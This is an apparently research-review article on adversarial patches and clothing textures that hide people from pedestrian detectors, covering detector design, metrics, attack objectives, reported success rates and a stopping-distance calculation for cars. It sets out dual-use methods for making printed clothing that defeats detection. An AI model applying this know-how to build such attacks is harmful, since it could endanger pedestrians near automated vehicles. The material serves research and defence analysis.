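# Adversarial patches and textures against person detectors, and the texture shortcut in adversarial training

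## What a person detector computes and how it is scored

A person detector is a neural network that takes in a camera image and returns a box around each person in it, with a confidence score for each box. Automated cars use such networks to find pedestrians, and robots and surveillance systems use them too. Someone with the right software can compute a coloured pattern that, when printed on a board, a T-shirt or a whole outfit, often makes a detector miss the person carrying or wearing it. Researchers call these patterns adversarial because they are optimised to make the network err.

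Adversarial training is a widely recognised defence in which engineers train the detector on correctly labelled images of people wearing adversarial patterns. *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible side effect, which it calls a patch texture shortcut. If the patterns repeatedly appear on people during training, the network can learn to treat the pattern itself as evidence of a person. It may then report people where there is only printed cloth. Whether a defence has this fault depends on what the detector computes and which errors the researchers count.

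### From image to boxes

The detector in *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) first uses a convolutional network, a stack of learned filters, to turn an image's pixels into a feature map. For a street photograph of a few people, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, the map is a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each holding a list of numbers that describe the part of the image around it. At every position the network places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, which makes roughly 20,000 candidates. For each one, a small network outputs an "objectness" score (how likely the box is to hold an object of any kind) and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object.

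Most of these candidates cover road, wall or sky, while many others overlap around each person. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next-highest remaining box. In Ren and colleagues' settings, about 2,000 boxes remain, and at test time the best 300 go on to a second stage. That stage gives each box a score for every class, such as person or car, and refines its edges. After duplicates are removed again, the user ignores every box that scores below a final threshold, such as 0.5.

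A hiding attack tries to make the detector miss a real object. To hide a person, it must therefore push the person score of every well-placed candidate box around the wearer below the threshold. If one of these boxes stays above the threshold, the detector still finds the person.

Training also needs a label for each candidate. Ren and colleagues label an anchor positive if it overlaps an annotated object by more than 0.7 (on a scale defined below) or is the best match for that object. They label it negative if its overlap with every object is below 0.3, and they leave the rest out of training. The positive label applies to the whole rectangle, so a person's clothes and anything printed on them are part of the region the network learns to score as an object.

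### Three families of detector

Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes together. The best-known family of one-stage detectors began with *You Only Look Once*, or YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015). The original YOLO divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell predicts two boxes, for 98 in all. The training target for a box's confidence is the probability that it holds an object multiplied by how well it overlaps that object. The person score is this confidence multiplied by the probability that the object is a person. YOLO ran at 45 frames a second, against 5 for Faster R-CNN with its larger network. It also made fewer than half as many background errors as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. Redmon and colleagues attribute this to YOLO processing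 the full image at once, which gives it more context. But it placed boxes less precisely and struggled with small objects in groups.

FCOS, a one-stage detector by Tian, Shen and colleagues (2019), does away with anchors. Each position on the feature map that falls inside an annotated box learns to predict four distances, *l*, *r*, *t* and *b*, to the left, right, top and bottom sides of the box. It also predicts a "centre-ness" value, whose training target is

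√( min(*l*, *r*)/max(*l*, *r*) × min(*t*, *b*)/max(*t*, *b*) ).

FCOS's centre-ness score equals 1 in the middle of the bounding box and falls towards 0 at its edges. FCOS multiplies it by the class score before removing duplicate detections, which favours predictions made from the middle of a person, about where a T-shirt print sits.

The third family uses transformers, networks in which every part of the input can influence the processing of every other part. DETR (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) was the first of these detectors to compete with Faster R-CNN on a standard benchmark. It has a fixed set of learned slots, called object queries, that is much larger than the number of objects in a typical image. Each slot outputs either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one slot, choosing the pairing with the lowest total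 mismatch, and the unpaired slots are trained to output "no object". The network therefore learns to avoid duplicates and needs no suppression step. The original DETR did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects but worse on small ones, which is a drawback for detecting distant pedestrians.

The families have since borrowed from one another. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) present a YOLO model that also works without non-maximum suppression, though they note that most convolutional detectors still depend on it. In the company's own tests, the YOLO26 models take 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics card. Research on attacks often uses much older models. For example, a 2022 paper on one of the main clothing attacks reports its results on YOLOv2.

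### Counting hits and errors

A predicted box almost never matches the annotated one exactly, so evaluators measure how closely they match with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 20 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.33. Under the usual cut-off of 0.5, the first prediction counts as correct and the second as false.

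Suppose a test set shows 10 people, and above the confidence threshold the detector draws 8 correct boxes and 2 false ones. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, 8 out of 10. Recall is the share of people it found, also 8 out of 10. If it drew 6 false boxes instead of 2, recall would stay at 0.8 but precision would fall to 8/14, or 0.57. Some papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.8 in the original example.

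All these figures depend on the confidence threshold, but average precision doesn't require choosing one. The evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and records precision each time another person is found. Average precision is the area under the resulting precision–recall curve, and AP50 is average precision with the IoU cut-off at 0.5. In the example, if both false boxes rank below all 8 correct ones, precision is 1.0 at each correct box and AP50 is 8/10, or 0.80. If both false boxes rank first, precision at the correct boxes is 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and so on up to 8/10, and AP50 is about 0.51 (without the smoothing that some benchmarks apply). False boxes at the bottom of the ranking do not lower AP50, which is one reason a texture shortcut can go undetected by this measure. General benchmarks often average over several stricter IoU cut-offs in addition to 0.5, which gives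 lower figures that are not comparable with AP50.

Papers on attacks adapt these measures, and their differing conventions can be confusing. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (2022), which introduced the AdvTexture clothing attack, uses the detector's own boxes on unaltered images as the ground truth, keeping those with confidence of at least 0.5. The score on unaltered images is therefore 1.000 by construction, and a lower score on attacked images means a stronger attack. People the detector missed in the unaltered images are not counted. For a defence, a higher AP on attacked images is better because it means the detector still finds the people in them.

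Attack success rate is the share of attacked people that the detector misses, or of attacked frames in which it misses the person, at a stated threshold. If a detector misses 2 of 10 people in ordinary clothes and 7 of the same 10 in patterned shirts, the attack success rate is 70%, and the pattern accounts for 50 of those 70 percentage points.

*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) points out that the IoU cut-off can also inflate the figure. Suppose the pattern makes the detector draw a box of the right height but 100 pixels wide around the 40-pixel-wide pedestrian. The IoU is 0.4 and the evaluator records a successful attack, although the detector has clearly reacted to the person. The paper's attack, AdvCaT, keeps a high success rate even with the cut-off at 0.01, which is much better evidence that the detector no longer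 outputs a box for the person.

A false positive rate is calculated over a count of negatives, but an image has no natural number of places without a person. Researchers can instead fix a set of inputs that contain no people and report the share in which the detector finds one. To measure the texture shortcut, they use inputs that show the adversarial pattern without a person, for instance on an empty garment. If the detector draws a person box on 30 of 100 such inputs, the texture false positive rate is 30%.

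### Kinds of adversarial change

In the original sense, an adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, write it as *x* + δ, where *x* is an image that the model classifies correctly and δ is a change whose size, ‖δ‖, stays below a small limit ε. A common measure of size is the l∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. With a limit of 4/255, every pixel may change by up to about 1.6% of the brightness range, which people rarely notice.

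An attacker on the street can hardly make such a change, since it covers the sky and the road as well as the person and requires access to the image file. In a physical attack, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the attacker manufactures the pattern, and a camera then captures it under particular light, distance and angle. In their notation, the model receives *x* + *R*(*M*(δ), *c*), where *M* is manufacturing, *R* is the camera's re-sampling and *c* is the conditions. Printing and photography destroy fine detail, so a change held to a tiny ε would probably not survive them. Physical attackers therefore give up invisibility and use strong, visible patterns on a limited surface.

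An adversarial patch is a bounded printed pattern, usually square. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses a typical one, a square of 160 by 160 pixels that is rescaled and placed at the centre of each person, leaving the head and limbs visible. It pastes the patch into images with software, and the "physical" in its title refers to what the assumed attacker could do. Many results in this literature are also digital, which makes them weaker evidence of how a patch would perform on the street than results from printed cloth.

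An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface. A patch on the chest is hidden from the camera when the wearer turns round. AdvTexture repeats its pattern over the entire garment so that some of it faces the camera from any side, as *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) explains. AdvCaT shapes its texture to look like ordinary camouflage clothing. Patches and textures make up the physically realisable attacks. According to *PBCAT* (2025), work on detectors focuses mostly on these attacks, whereas research on image classifiers has often concentrated on l∞ changes.

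### What the attacker knows

A pattern's performance also depends on how much access its maker had to the detector. A white-box attacker knows the detector's architecture and learned weights, and can calculate how changing each pixel of the pattern would raise or lower the person score. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to place the patch on every person in a set of training images and then adjust it until the detection scores fall.

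A transfer attacker has no access to the target detector, so they optimise the pattern on another model and hope it works on the target too. This is the more realistic position for a pedestrian in a printed shirt, who doesn't know which detector the next car runs. Transfer attacks are usually weaker, so a defence tested only against them may look better than it is.

An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises against the whole defended system. This is the most important test of a security claim. Suppose engineers put a filter in front of the detector to blur suspicious regions. Someone who has full access to the detector but ignores the filter is a white-box attacker of the detector alone, and the filter may well stop their patch. An adaptive attacker includes the filter in the optimisation to find a pattern that survives it.

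### Missed pedestrians and phantom ones

In a car, other software uses the detector's output. According to the survey *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Roman, Sirjue and colleagues, 2026), boxes, class labels and confidence scores influence how the vehicle estimates risk and responds. The car may brake late or not at all if the detector misses a pedestrian, and it may brake hard on a clear road with traffic close behind if the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Missing a pedestrian is usually the deadlier error, but repeated false stops are also dangerous and would put people off riding in the car.

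Lowering the confidence threshold can reduce missed people but increase false boxes. In the example above, a lower threshold might find a ninth person but add 4 false boxes, which would raise recall from 0.8 to 0.9 and reduce precision from 0.8 to 0.6. Adversarial training can make a similar trade that is harder to notice. A detector might report a person wherever an adversarial pattern appears. Every wearer of a patterned shirt would then get a box, so the attack success rate would be close to zero, and a test set in which only people carry the pattern would not reveal the fault. The same detector would also report a person when the shirt hangs on a fence. Huang and colleagues measured this error directly. A detector trained with a baseline method that they call AT-Mix reported people on 46.9% of texture-only inputs, and one trained with their own method did so on 7.3%.

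## How a printed pattern hides a person

Engineers train a detector by adjusting the network's weights. To make a hiding pattern, an attacker keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the pattern's colours a little at a time. After hundreds of passes through a set of photographs of people, the attacker prints the result.

### The attack objective

Most attacks on person detectors minimise some version of the same quantity. For a pattern *p* it is

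*L*(*p*) = E[ *f*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *t*)) ] + α·TV(*p*) + β·NP(*p*).

In this formula, *x* is a photograph with people in it, and *t* is a random choice of viewing conditions, such as the size, angle and brightness of the pattern. The function *A* places the pattern on each person under those conditions, and *f* is the detector's confidence that it still sees a person. E is the average over photographs and conditions. TV penalises pixel noise, NP penalises unprintable colours, and the attacker chooses their weights, α and β.

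Averaging over many photographs makes the pattern work on people who do not appear in them. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* uses the Inria Person dataset, a collection of pedestrian photographs, with 614 images to make the pattern and 288 others to test it. It defines *f* as the average confidence of all the boxes the detector outputs. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* uses only the confidence of the box that best overlaps the person.

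Researchers call the average over *t* "expectation over transformation". Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018) and used it to make an adversarial 3D-printed turtle. A pattern tuned to a single view could depend on a particular stripe landing on a particular pixel, so a crease or a step sideways would ruin it. Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the software draws a few at random at each optimization step. AdvTexture varies the scale, brightness, contrast and noise. It also bends the pattern with a thin plate spline, which moves a few control points and smoothly shifts the surface between them, roughly as cloth wrinkles.

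The best evidence that simulating cloth deformation during optimisation matters comes from printed clothes. The AdvCaT researchers made one outfit with this simulation and another without it. The first hid its wearers from Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of video frames, compared with 19.27% for the second and 0% for an outfit in random camouflage.

TV stands for total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

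TV(*p*) = Σ ( |*p*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*i*+1, *j*)| + |*p*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*i*, *j*+1)| ).

Suppose the pattern is 300 pixels wide and the wearer's chest is 60 pixels wide in the camera image. Each camera pixel then averages a 5-by-5 block of pattern pixels. A fine black-and-white checkerboard would reach the detector as plain grey, while broad shapes would stay visible. Total variation is very high for the checkerboard and low for the broad shapes, so the penalty makes the optimisation favour patterns that printing and photography preserve.

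The NP (non-printability) term deals with colours that a screen can show but ink on cloth can't reproduce. One way to define it is to add up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour on a list of printable ones. Without some such correction, the attacker may optimise a vivid green and get a dull one from the printer. AdvTexture leaves this term out. AdvCaT replaces it with a formula that predicts how each digital colour will look after printing, which the researchers fitted by printing a palette of 729 colours on cloth and photographing it. The optimisation then uses the predicted colours.

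### From a hand-held board to a whole garment

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé started this line of work with *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019). Their patch, which later papers call AdvPatch, goes on a piece of cardboard that a person holds in front of the body. When the AdvTexture researchers pasted AdvPatch onto people in the Inria test photographs, the average precision of YOLOv2 fell from 1.000 to 0.352. A texture of random colours in the same place lowered it only to 0.963, so the patch does much more than cover the torso. An average precision of 0.352 does not mean that the detector missed 65% of the people.

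When the wearer turns, part of the patch moves out of the camera's view, which the AdvTexture paper calls the segment-missing problem. Repeating the patch all over the garment doesn't reliably solve this, because the camera then tends to see the edges of several copies and no complete one. With random crops from a cloth tiled with AdvPatch, YOLOv2's average precision rose back to 0.827.

AdvTexture produces cloth on which every crop is adversarial. The researchers first train a generator, a small network that turns a grid of random numbers into an image. Each of its layers applies the same filters at every position, so all crops of a given size have the same statistical properties. If crops of one size lower the detector's confidence, the generator can produce cloth of any size whose crops do the same. The loss also rewards the generator for making different patterns from different random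 numbers.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the generator and search for the best 4 by 4 block of input numbers. During the search, they treat the block's left and right edges as joined, and likewise its top and bottom, and take random crops across the joins. The resulting pattern can therefore repeat along a bolt of cloth without the attack weakening where the repeats meet. Random crops from this cloth cut average precision to 0.362, nearly as low as a complete AdvPatch did. The generator without the second stage cut it to 0.470, and optimising the pixels directly with wrap-around crops cut it to 0.664, so both stages contribute.

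For the physical test, a tailor sewed T-shirts, skirts and dresses from printed polyester. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 metres away, once in a laboratory and once on a brick walkway, which gave 192 frames for each garment. For this test, the researchers averaged the attack success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. It was 74.3% for T-shirts designed to fool YOLOv2 and 93.0% for those designed to fool Faster R-CNN, against 8.7% and 0% for random colours. Success against YOLOv2 was close to 100% from the front and back and lower from the side, where less cloth is visible.

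The researchers got the 70.1% result for YOLOv3 after halving the size of the video frames, which a pedestrian could not make a car's software do. YOLOv3 predicts large, medium and small boxes in separate branches, and the pattern had probably adapted mainly to the medium one. The people in the full-size frames were too large for that branch.

AdvTexture's IoU cut-off of 0.5 raises a larger doubt. When the AdvCaT researchers tested AdvTexture on rendered figures against Faster R-CNN, its success rate was 99.98% at that cut-off, 21.73% at 0.1 and 1.44% at 0.01. In nearly every case, the detector still drew a person box that touched the wearer, but the box had the wrong size or position. A car could still brake for such a box. The AdvTexture experiments with real clothes may include many such cases too.

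### Fitting camouflage to a body model

AdvCaT restricts the pattern to something people already wear. The attacker fixes a few colours and scatters control points of each colour over the cloth. Each pixel takes roughly the colour of the nearest point, which divides the cloth into irregular polygons like those of military camouflage. "Nearest" is an all-or-nothing rule, though, and doesn't tell the attacker which way to move a point. The paper therefore gives each colour a probability. For a pixel at position *u*, the probability of colour *k* is proportional to

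Σ exp( −‖*u* − *b*‖ / *s* ),

where the sum runs over the control points *b* of that colour and *s* sets how gradual the transition is. The attacker can now calculate how the detector's confidence responds when a control point moves. A penalty keeps points of the same colour apart so that the polygons don't shrink to specks, which does much the same job as the total variation term.

The researchers then put the camouflage on a computer model of a person in a T-shirt and trousers, in front of one of 376 background photographs. The rendering method lets the software calculate how the control points affect the detector's confidence, and the software favours camera angles where that confidence is still high.

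A garment's texture is stored as flat pieces, like a sewing pattern, and the edges that meet at a seam lie far apart on the sheet. Bending the sheet directly to simulate folds would make bits of the back appear on the front. AdvCaT instead maps the pieces to a second layout in which joined edges touch, bends that layout, and maps the result back.

On rendered images, with an IoU cut-off of 0.1, AdvCaT had a success rate of 99.36% against Faster R-CNN, about 94.5% against YOLOv3 and 88.77% against Deformable DETR, a successor of DETR. Random camouflage scored between 1% and 6%. The 85.94% for printed clothes comes from tests with three actors who turned in front of a camera 3 metres away, indoors and outdoors, again with 192 frames per outfit.

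The adversarial shirt looks reasonably natural. In a survey of 93 people, it scored 4.89 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, while two shirts with common textures scored 5.05 and 6.08.

### Photographs and renderings together

Photographs show many different people, but the attacker can only paste a patch onto them as a flat picture. A 3D model correctly reproduces how the patch folds and how it looks from different angles, but usually shows the same one or two bodies. *AdvReal* (2025) optimises a patch on photographs and 3D models together. Its loss is the sum of the detection confidence on Inria photographs, the detection confidence on rendered figures in street scenes, and 2.5 times the patch's total variation.

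The rendering places folds where the cloth is under stress, such as near the joints, and adjusts the figure's brightness and contrast to the background. *AdvReal* also randomly strengthens or weakens the output of some of the detector's layers on each pass during optimisation. The patch must therefore work against many slightly different networks, which should help it against a network the attacker has never seen.

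The attack success rate was 87.45% without the new folds, the lighting and scale matching, or the random alterations, and 93.72% with all three, a modest gain. With only the folds and the random alterations, it was 87.01%, slightly less than with none of the three. Combining photographs and renderings may explain more of the patch's strength, but this comparison didn't test that.

In its main comparison, *AdvReal* tests patches made for YOLOv2 against seven other detectors, using rendered figures. Its own patch succeeded in 70.13% of cases against YOLOv12, a 2025 model, compared with 16.45% for AdvPatch and 4.98% for random noise. The 70.13% comes from the digital experiments, although the abstract presents it as a result from physical scenarios. AdvTexture scored 19.70%, but this was a poor test of it because the researchers gave every pattern except AdvCaT the same limited area on the clothes.

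The researchers also printed the patches on long-sleeved tops and trousers, six on each top and eight on each pair of trousers. In good light and at 2 to 4 metres, the *AdvReal* clothes succeeded against YOLOv5 in 81% to 100% of photographs.

*AdvReal* is much better at distorting the detector's box than at removing it, so its success rate also depends on the IoU cut-off. A patch made for Faster R-CNN and tested against it had a success rate of 99.57% at an IoU of 0.5, 43.94% at 0.3 and 6.71% at 0.1. The corresponding figures against YOLOv2 were 86.80%, 59.31% and 45.02%.

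### Newer detectors and transfer

Two attacks from 2026 cover the whole outfit and use more realistic human models. One, *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), assembles camouflage from 76 small square tiles. The optimisation adjusts both the shapes inside each tile and which tile goes where, with penalties for edges that don't match. *AdvTiles* renders the person with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a body as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, against street backgrounds in sun, rain, dusk and darkness.

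Against YOLOv5, AdvTiles had a success rate of 97.5% on rendered images, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage. Wang and colleagues also tested older patterns both as separate patches and tiled over the whole outfit. Full coverage raised the success rate of AdvPatch from 12.6% to 62.1%, AdvTexture from 39.1% to 96.9% and AdvReal from 72.5% to 97.2%. Much of the strength of a modern adversarial outfit therefore seems to come from how much of the body it covers. The main advantage of AdvTiles is that it matches the highest of these rates while looking like camouflage. AdvCaT, the other camouflage attack, reached 73.6%.

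The random camouflage gives a baseline for these numbers. From the side, at 90 degrees, it had a 49.3% success rate in rendered images, so the detector was missing about half the figures without any attack. AdvTiles scored 96.1% at that angle, but only about 47 points of this are due to the pattern. From the front, random camouflage scored 24.0% and AdvTiles 98.3%. A test with real clothes is more convincing, because AdvTiles stayed above 90% at most angles while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

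Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) design camouflage against drones in *VFACamou*. They argue that lowering a detector's confidence may still leave a well-placed box, so their loss is the largest overlap between the true box and any person box above the confidence threshold. On rendered figures, a pattern made for Faster R-CNN had a success rate of 93.0% against that detector. The rate was nearly the same at every IoU cut-off from 0.01 to 0.5, which indicates that the boxes around the person had disappeared rather than shifted. When the optimisation did not vary the person's size, the rate fell to 58.96%.

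The table gives success rates for transfer attacks. The rows are not directly comparable, since the scenes and scoring differ.

| Attack | Made for | Success rate against other detectors | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 52.6%, RetinaNet 18.2%, Faster R-CNN 0% | Printed clothes, IoU 0.5 |
| AdvTexture | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet 90.0%, YOLOv2 61.7%, YOLOv3 23.7% | Printed clothes, IoU 0.5 |
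| AdvCaT | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN 92.2%, Deformable DETR 65.1%, YOLOv2 18.1% | Rendered, IoU 0.1 |
| *AdvReal* | YOLOv2 | YOLOv12 70.1%, Deformable DETR 59.1%, Faster R-CNN 51.1% | Rendered, IoU 0.5 |
| VFACamou | Faster R-CNN | FCOS 95.6%, YOLOv8 66.1%, YOLOv9 56.3% | Rendered, IoU 0.1 |
| AdvTiles | YOLOv8 | FCOS 97.2%, YOLOv5 75.8%, YOLO26 63.2% | Rendered |

Patterns often transfer well between similar detectors. Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN by also outlining each object, and patterns made for one usually work on the other. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. AdvTexture clothes made for Faster R-CNN worked fairly well on YOLOv2, but those made for YOLOv2 didn't work on Faster R-CNN at all. Yan and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Their pattern for YOLOv8 succeeded against YOLOv9 in only 13.6% of cases, far fewer than their pattern for Faster R-CNN.

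*AdvReal* suggests that two-stage detectors and transformers are inherently harder to attack, because the proposal stage filters out adversarial signals and a transformer's attention dilutes a local pattern. The evidence for this is weak. A pattern made for YOLOv2 will do worse on a detector that works differently, and AdvCaT and VFACamou both defeated the two-stage Faster R-CNN when optimised against it, even with very loose IoU cut-offs.

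Recent general-purpose detectors are still vulnerable. The AdvTiles pattern made for YOLOv8 hid about 63% of rendered figures from YOLO26. However, the test was digital and the detector had no special defence, and a car maker would train its own network on its own driving data. The YOLOv12 in *AdvReal*'s tests was also a small version that needs less than a twentieth of the computation of the Faster R-CNN it was compared with.

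Papers also report very different success rates for the same attack. AdvCaT's success rate against Faster R-CNN is 99.36% in its own paper, 3.64% in Yan and colleagues' tests and 0% in *AdvReal*'s. *AdvReal* attributes the failure to fine texture that blurs at a distance, but its simulated people stood only 1 to 4 metres from the virtual camera, and AdvCaT's printed clothes worked well at 3 metres. Different body models, smaller images or a poor copy of the pattern could also explain the gap. Researchers have little incentive to optimise a competitor's method, so a baseline figure from a rival paper deserves less trust than a result from the attack's own paper on printed clothes with a proper control.

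### Why the pattern outweighs the head and limbs

Someone in an adversarial T-shirt still has a visible head, arms and legs, and a human observer would easily recognize a person. A plausible explanation for the detector's failure is that it adds up evidence. In a much simplified example, the head contributes +2 to the person score, the limbs +2 and an ordinary torso +1. The total of 5 corresponds to a confidence of 0.99 on the usual logistic scale. If a pattern makes the torso contribute −5, the total falls to −1 and the confidence to 0.27, although the head and limbs contribute as much as before. Ordinary clothes never produce such a value, so ordinary training does not penalize it. The candidate boxes around a person also draw on much of the same image region, so one pattern can lower all their scores.

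Real detectors are not simple sums, and none of these attack papers measures the contributions of body parts in this way. Several experiments do bear on the question:

- Random colours and random camouflage have little effect in most tests. This rules out the idea that covering the torso, or wearing something unusual, is enough.
- The amount of pattern matters. In the AdvTexture experiments a dress had a success rate of 89.3% and a skirt 28.7%. This fits the idea of competing evidence, although a dress also hides more of the body's outline than a skirt does.
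- The effect doesn't depend on one spot. When the *AdvReal* researchers covered the middle ninth of their patch with a grey square, it still had a success rate of 84.20% against YOLOv2.

*AdvReal* offers another explanation, that the patch captures the detector's attention. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions to which a network's output is most sensitive. The map covered the person's head and torso when there was no patch, but concentrated on the patch when one was added. These maps show where the network is sensitive, not why the score falls, since a heat map would highlight any pattern that strongly affects the result. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change only the network's response to the patch and see whether it detects the person again.

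They also suggest that edges and gradients in the patch resemble parts of a human body and activate the units in the network that respond to people. Nobody has tested this either, and this effect alone would raise the person score. It might help explain stray boxes, though. In Wang and colleagues' AdvTiles tests, YOLOv5 had a recall of 2.8% and a precision of 8.4% when the *AdvReal* pattern was tiled over a whole outfit. It produced roughly eleven false person boxes for every correct one, so such a pattern can sometimes make even an undefended detector report people in the wrong place.

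## What changes on the road: distance, motion and camera position

Most of the clothing tests described so far put the wearer 2 to 4 metres from a fixed camera. A car's camera first picks up a pedestrian from tens of metres away and takes many images a second as the car approaches, so the pattern has to keep working at changing sizes and angles. In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether any printed object could keep fooling a detector under these conditions, and they used stop signs as the test case.

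### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

Evtimov and colleagues made stop signs that image classifiers misread. They covered some with a poster that looked like a faded stop sign and put stickers on others. To test the signs on video from a moving car, they cropped each frame to the sign, shrank the crop to 32 by 32 pixels and gave it to a classifier.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same photographs and videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The researchers published the videos but no counts, because they thought the effect was too obvious to need statistics.

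Lu and colleagues attributed the difference between classifiers and detectors to cropping. When a sign always fills the crop, the classifier's input is much the same from 5 metres as from 30. A detector has to find its own box, which is never exactly right, so the pattern reaches the network at varying sizes and positions. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

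Two months later, three of the four researchers made one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 videos to optimise patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score, and kept the rest for validation and testing. When they digitally pasted the three resulting patterns into the frames, the detector found only 12 of 260 signs.

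The printed versions did much worse when the researchers stuck them on a real stop sign and drove past. Faster R-CNN detected the signs with the first two patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for ordinary signs nearby, so these patterns had little or no effect. The third pattern was far more extreme and cut detection from 74% to 37%. The comparison probably understates the third pattern's effect, because the altered signs were 30 inches wide and the ordinary ones were 20.

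The third pattern worked mainly from a distance. Adding up the published counts, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in 14 of 89 frames at long range, 8 of 51 at medium range and 56 of 69 (81%) at close range, where the rate for ordinary signs was not much higher, at 91%. A car would often have missed the sign at first and detected it later. Lu and colleagues also tried confining the pattern to a small area, like a sticker, but this only occasionally hid distant signs, even in software.

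The second paper settled the main question by showing that a printed object could fool a standard detector. It also suggested that a detector's search for boxes acts as a natural defence. Later clothing attacks make that look too optimistic, although they had a different target and used much better simulations of the physical world. The large gap between results for pasted and printed patterns is still a good reason to distrust digital results.

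### How many pixels a pattern gets

For an object facing the camera, the width or height in the image is approximately

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size ÷ distance.

The table assumes a focal length of 1,266 pixels, a plausible value for a forward-facing car camera. This focal length gives a field of view of about 65 degrees in an image 1,600 pixels wide.

| Distance | Patch 0.4 m wide | Person 1.7 m tall | Width of cloth per pixel |
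|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 169 pixels | 717 pixels | 0.2 cm |
| 10 m | 51 pixels | 215 pixels | 0.8 cm |
| 20 m | 25 pixels | 108 pixels | 1.6 cm |
| 40 m | 13 pixels | 54 pixels | 3.2 cm |

At 40 metres, stripes narrower than about 3 centimetres blend into an even colour, so the patch has room for only about six pairs of dark and light stripes. Detectors often shrink the image before processing it. If the width is reduced from 1,600 to 640 pixels, the patch at 40 metres is only 5 pixels wide and the person about 22 pixels high, so only very large shapes remain visible.

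Distance also helps the attacker by making the person harder to detect. At 40 metres, a face or a hand disappears just as the fine detail of a printed pattern does, so a detector would miss some distant people even without a pattern.

How much a distant miss matters depends on the car's speed. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 metres a second), its software needs half a second to react, and it brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road. The stopping distance is

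13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 21 metres.

If the pattern fails when the car is still 30 metres away, the car can stop in time, but if it keeps working until the car is 15 metres away, the car can only slow down. Under the same assumptions, the stopping distance is about 9 metres at 30 km/h and 69 metres at 100 km/h. To cause a collision at 50 km/h, a pattern therefore has to work from wherever the detector would normally first find the person down to about 21 metres, so its performance at 3 metres hardly matters. At 21 metres, a 0.4-metre patch is 24 pixels wide.

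Two papers from April 2026 claim that their patches work in the physical world and transfer between detectors, but neither reports success rates at such distances. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents TriPatch, which uses a loss that lowers the person score, pushes boxes away from their correct positions and tries to disrupt non-maximum suppression. On the Inria photographs, TriPatch patches made for the detector under attack cut mean average precision to 6.95% for YOLOv9 and 28.40% for Faster R-CNN, compared with 15.78% and 39.41% for AdvPatch. As in the AdvTexture tests, the detector's output on unaltered images counts as 100%.

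For the physical test, Yan and colleagues printed patches 24 centimetres wide and ran 20 trials at each combination of three angles and three distances (0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres). They describe 1.5 metres as far range. In the car camera assumed above, such a patch would be about 200 pixels wide at that distance and 15 at the stopping distance of 21 metres. The results may be relevant to a camera in a doorway, but they are very weak evidence of how the patches would work against a car's camera.

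*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) optimises a patch called AdvAD on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, adjusting the weight given to each detector during the process. The test on SSD, a one-stage detector not used in the optimisation, is the best evidence that the patch transfers. On photographs from the COCO dataset, AdvAD cut SSD's mean average precision over all object classes to 32.08%, compared with 37.47% for AdvPatch and 56.19% for random noise. The effect is real, but it is only a modest improvement on AdvPatch, which dates from 2019.

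The driving part of the study is limited. Zhu and colleagues put their patches on trucks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran a detector on images from several viewpoints. No program drove a car based on the detector's output. For the printed patches, they give example pictures but no success rates.

### Moving people and cameras above the street

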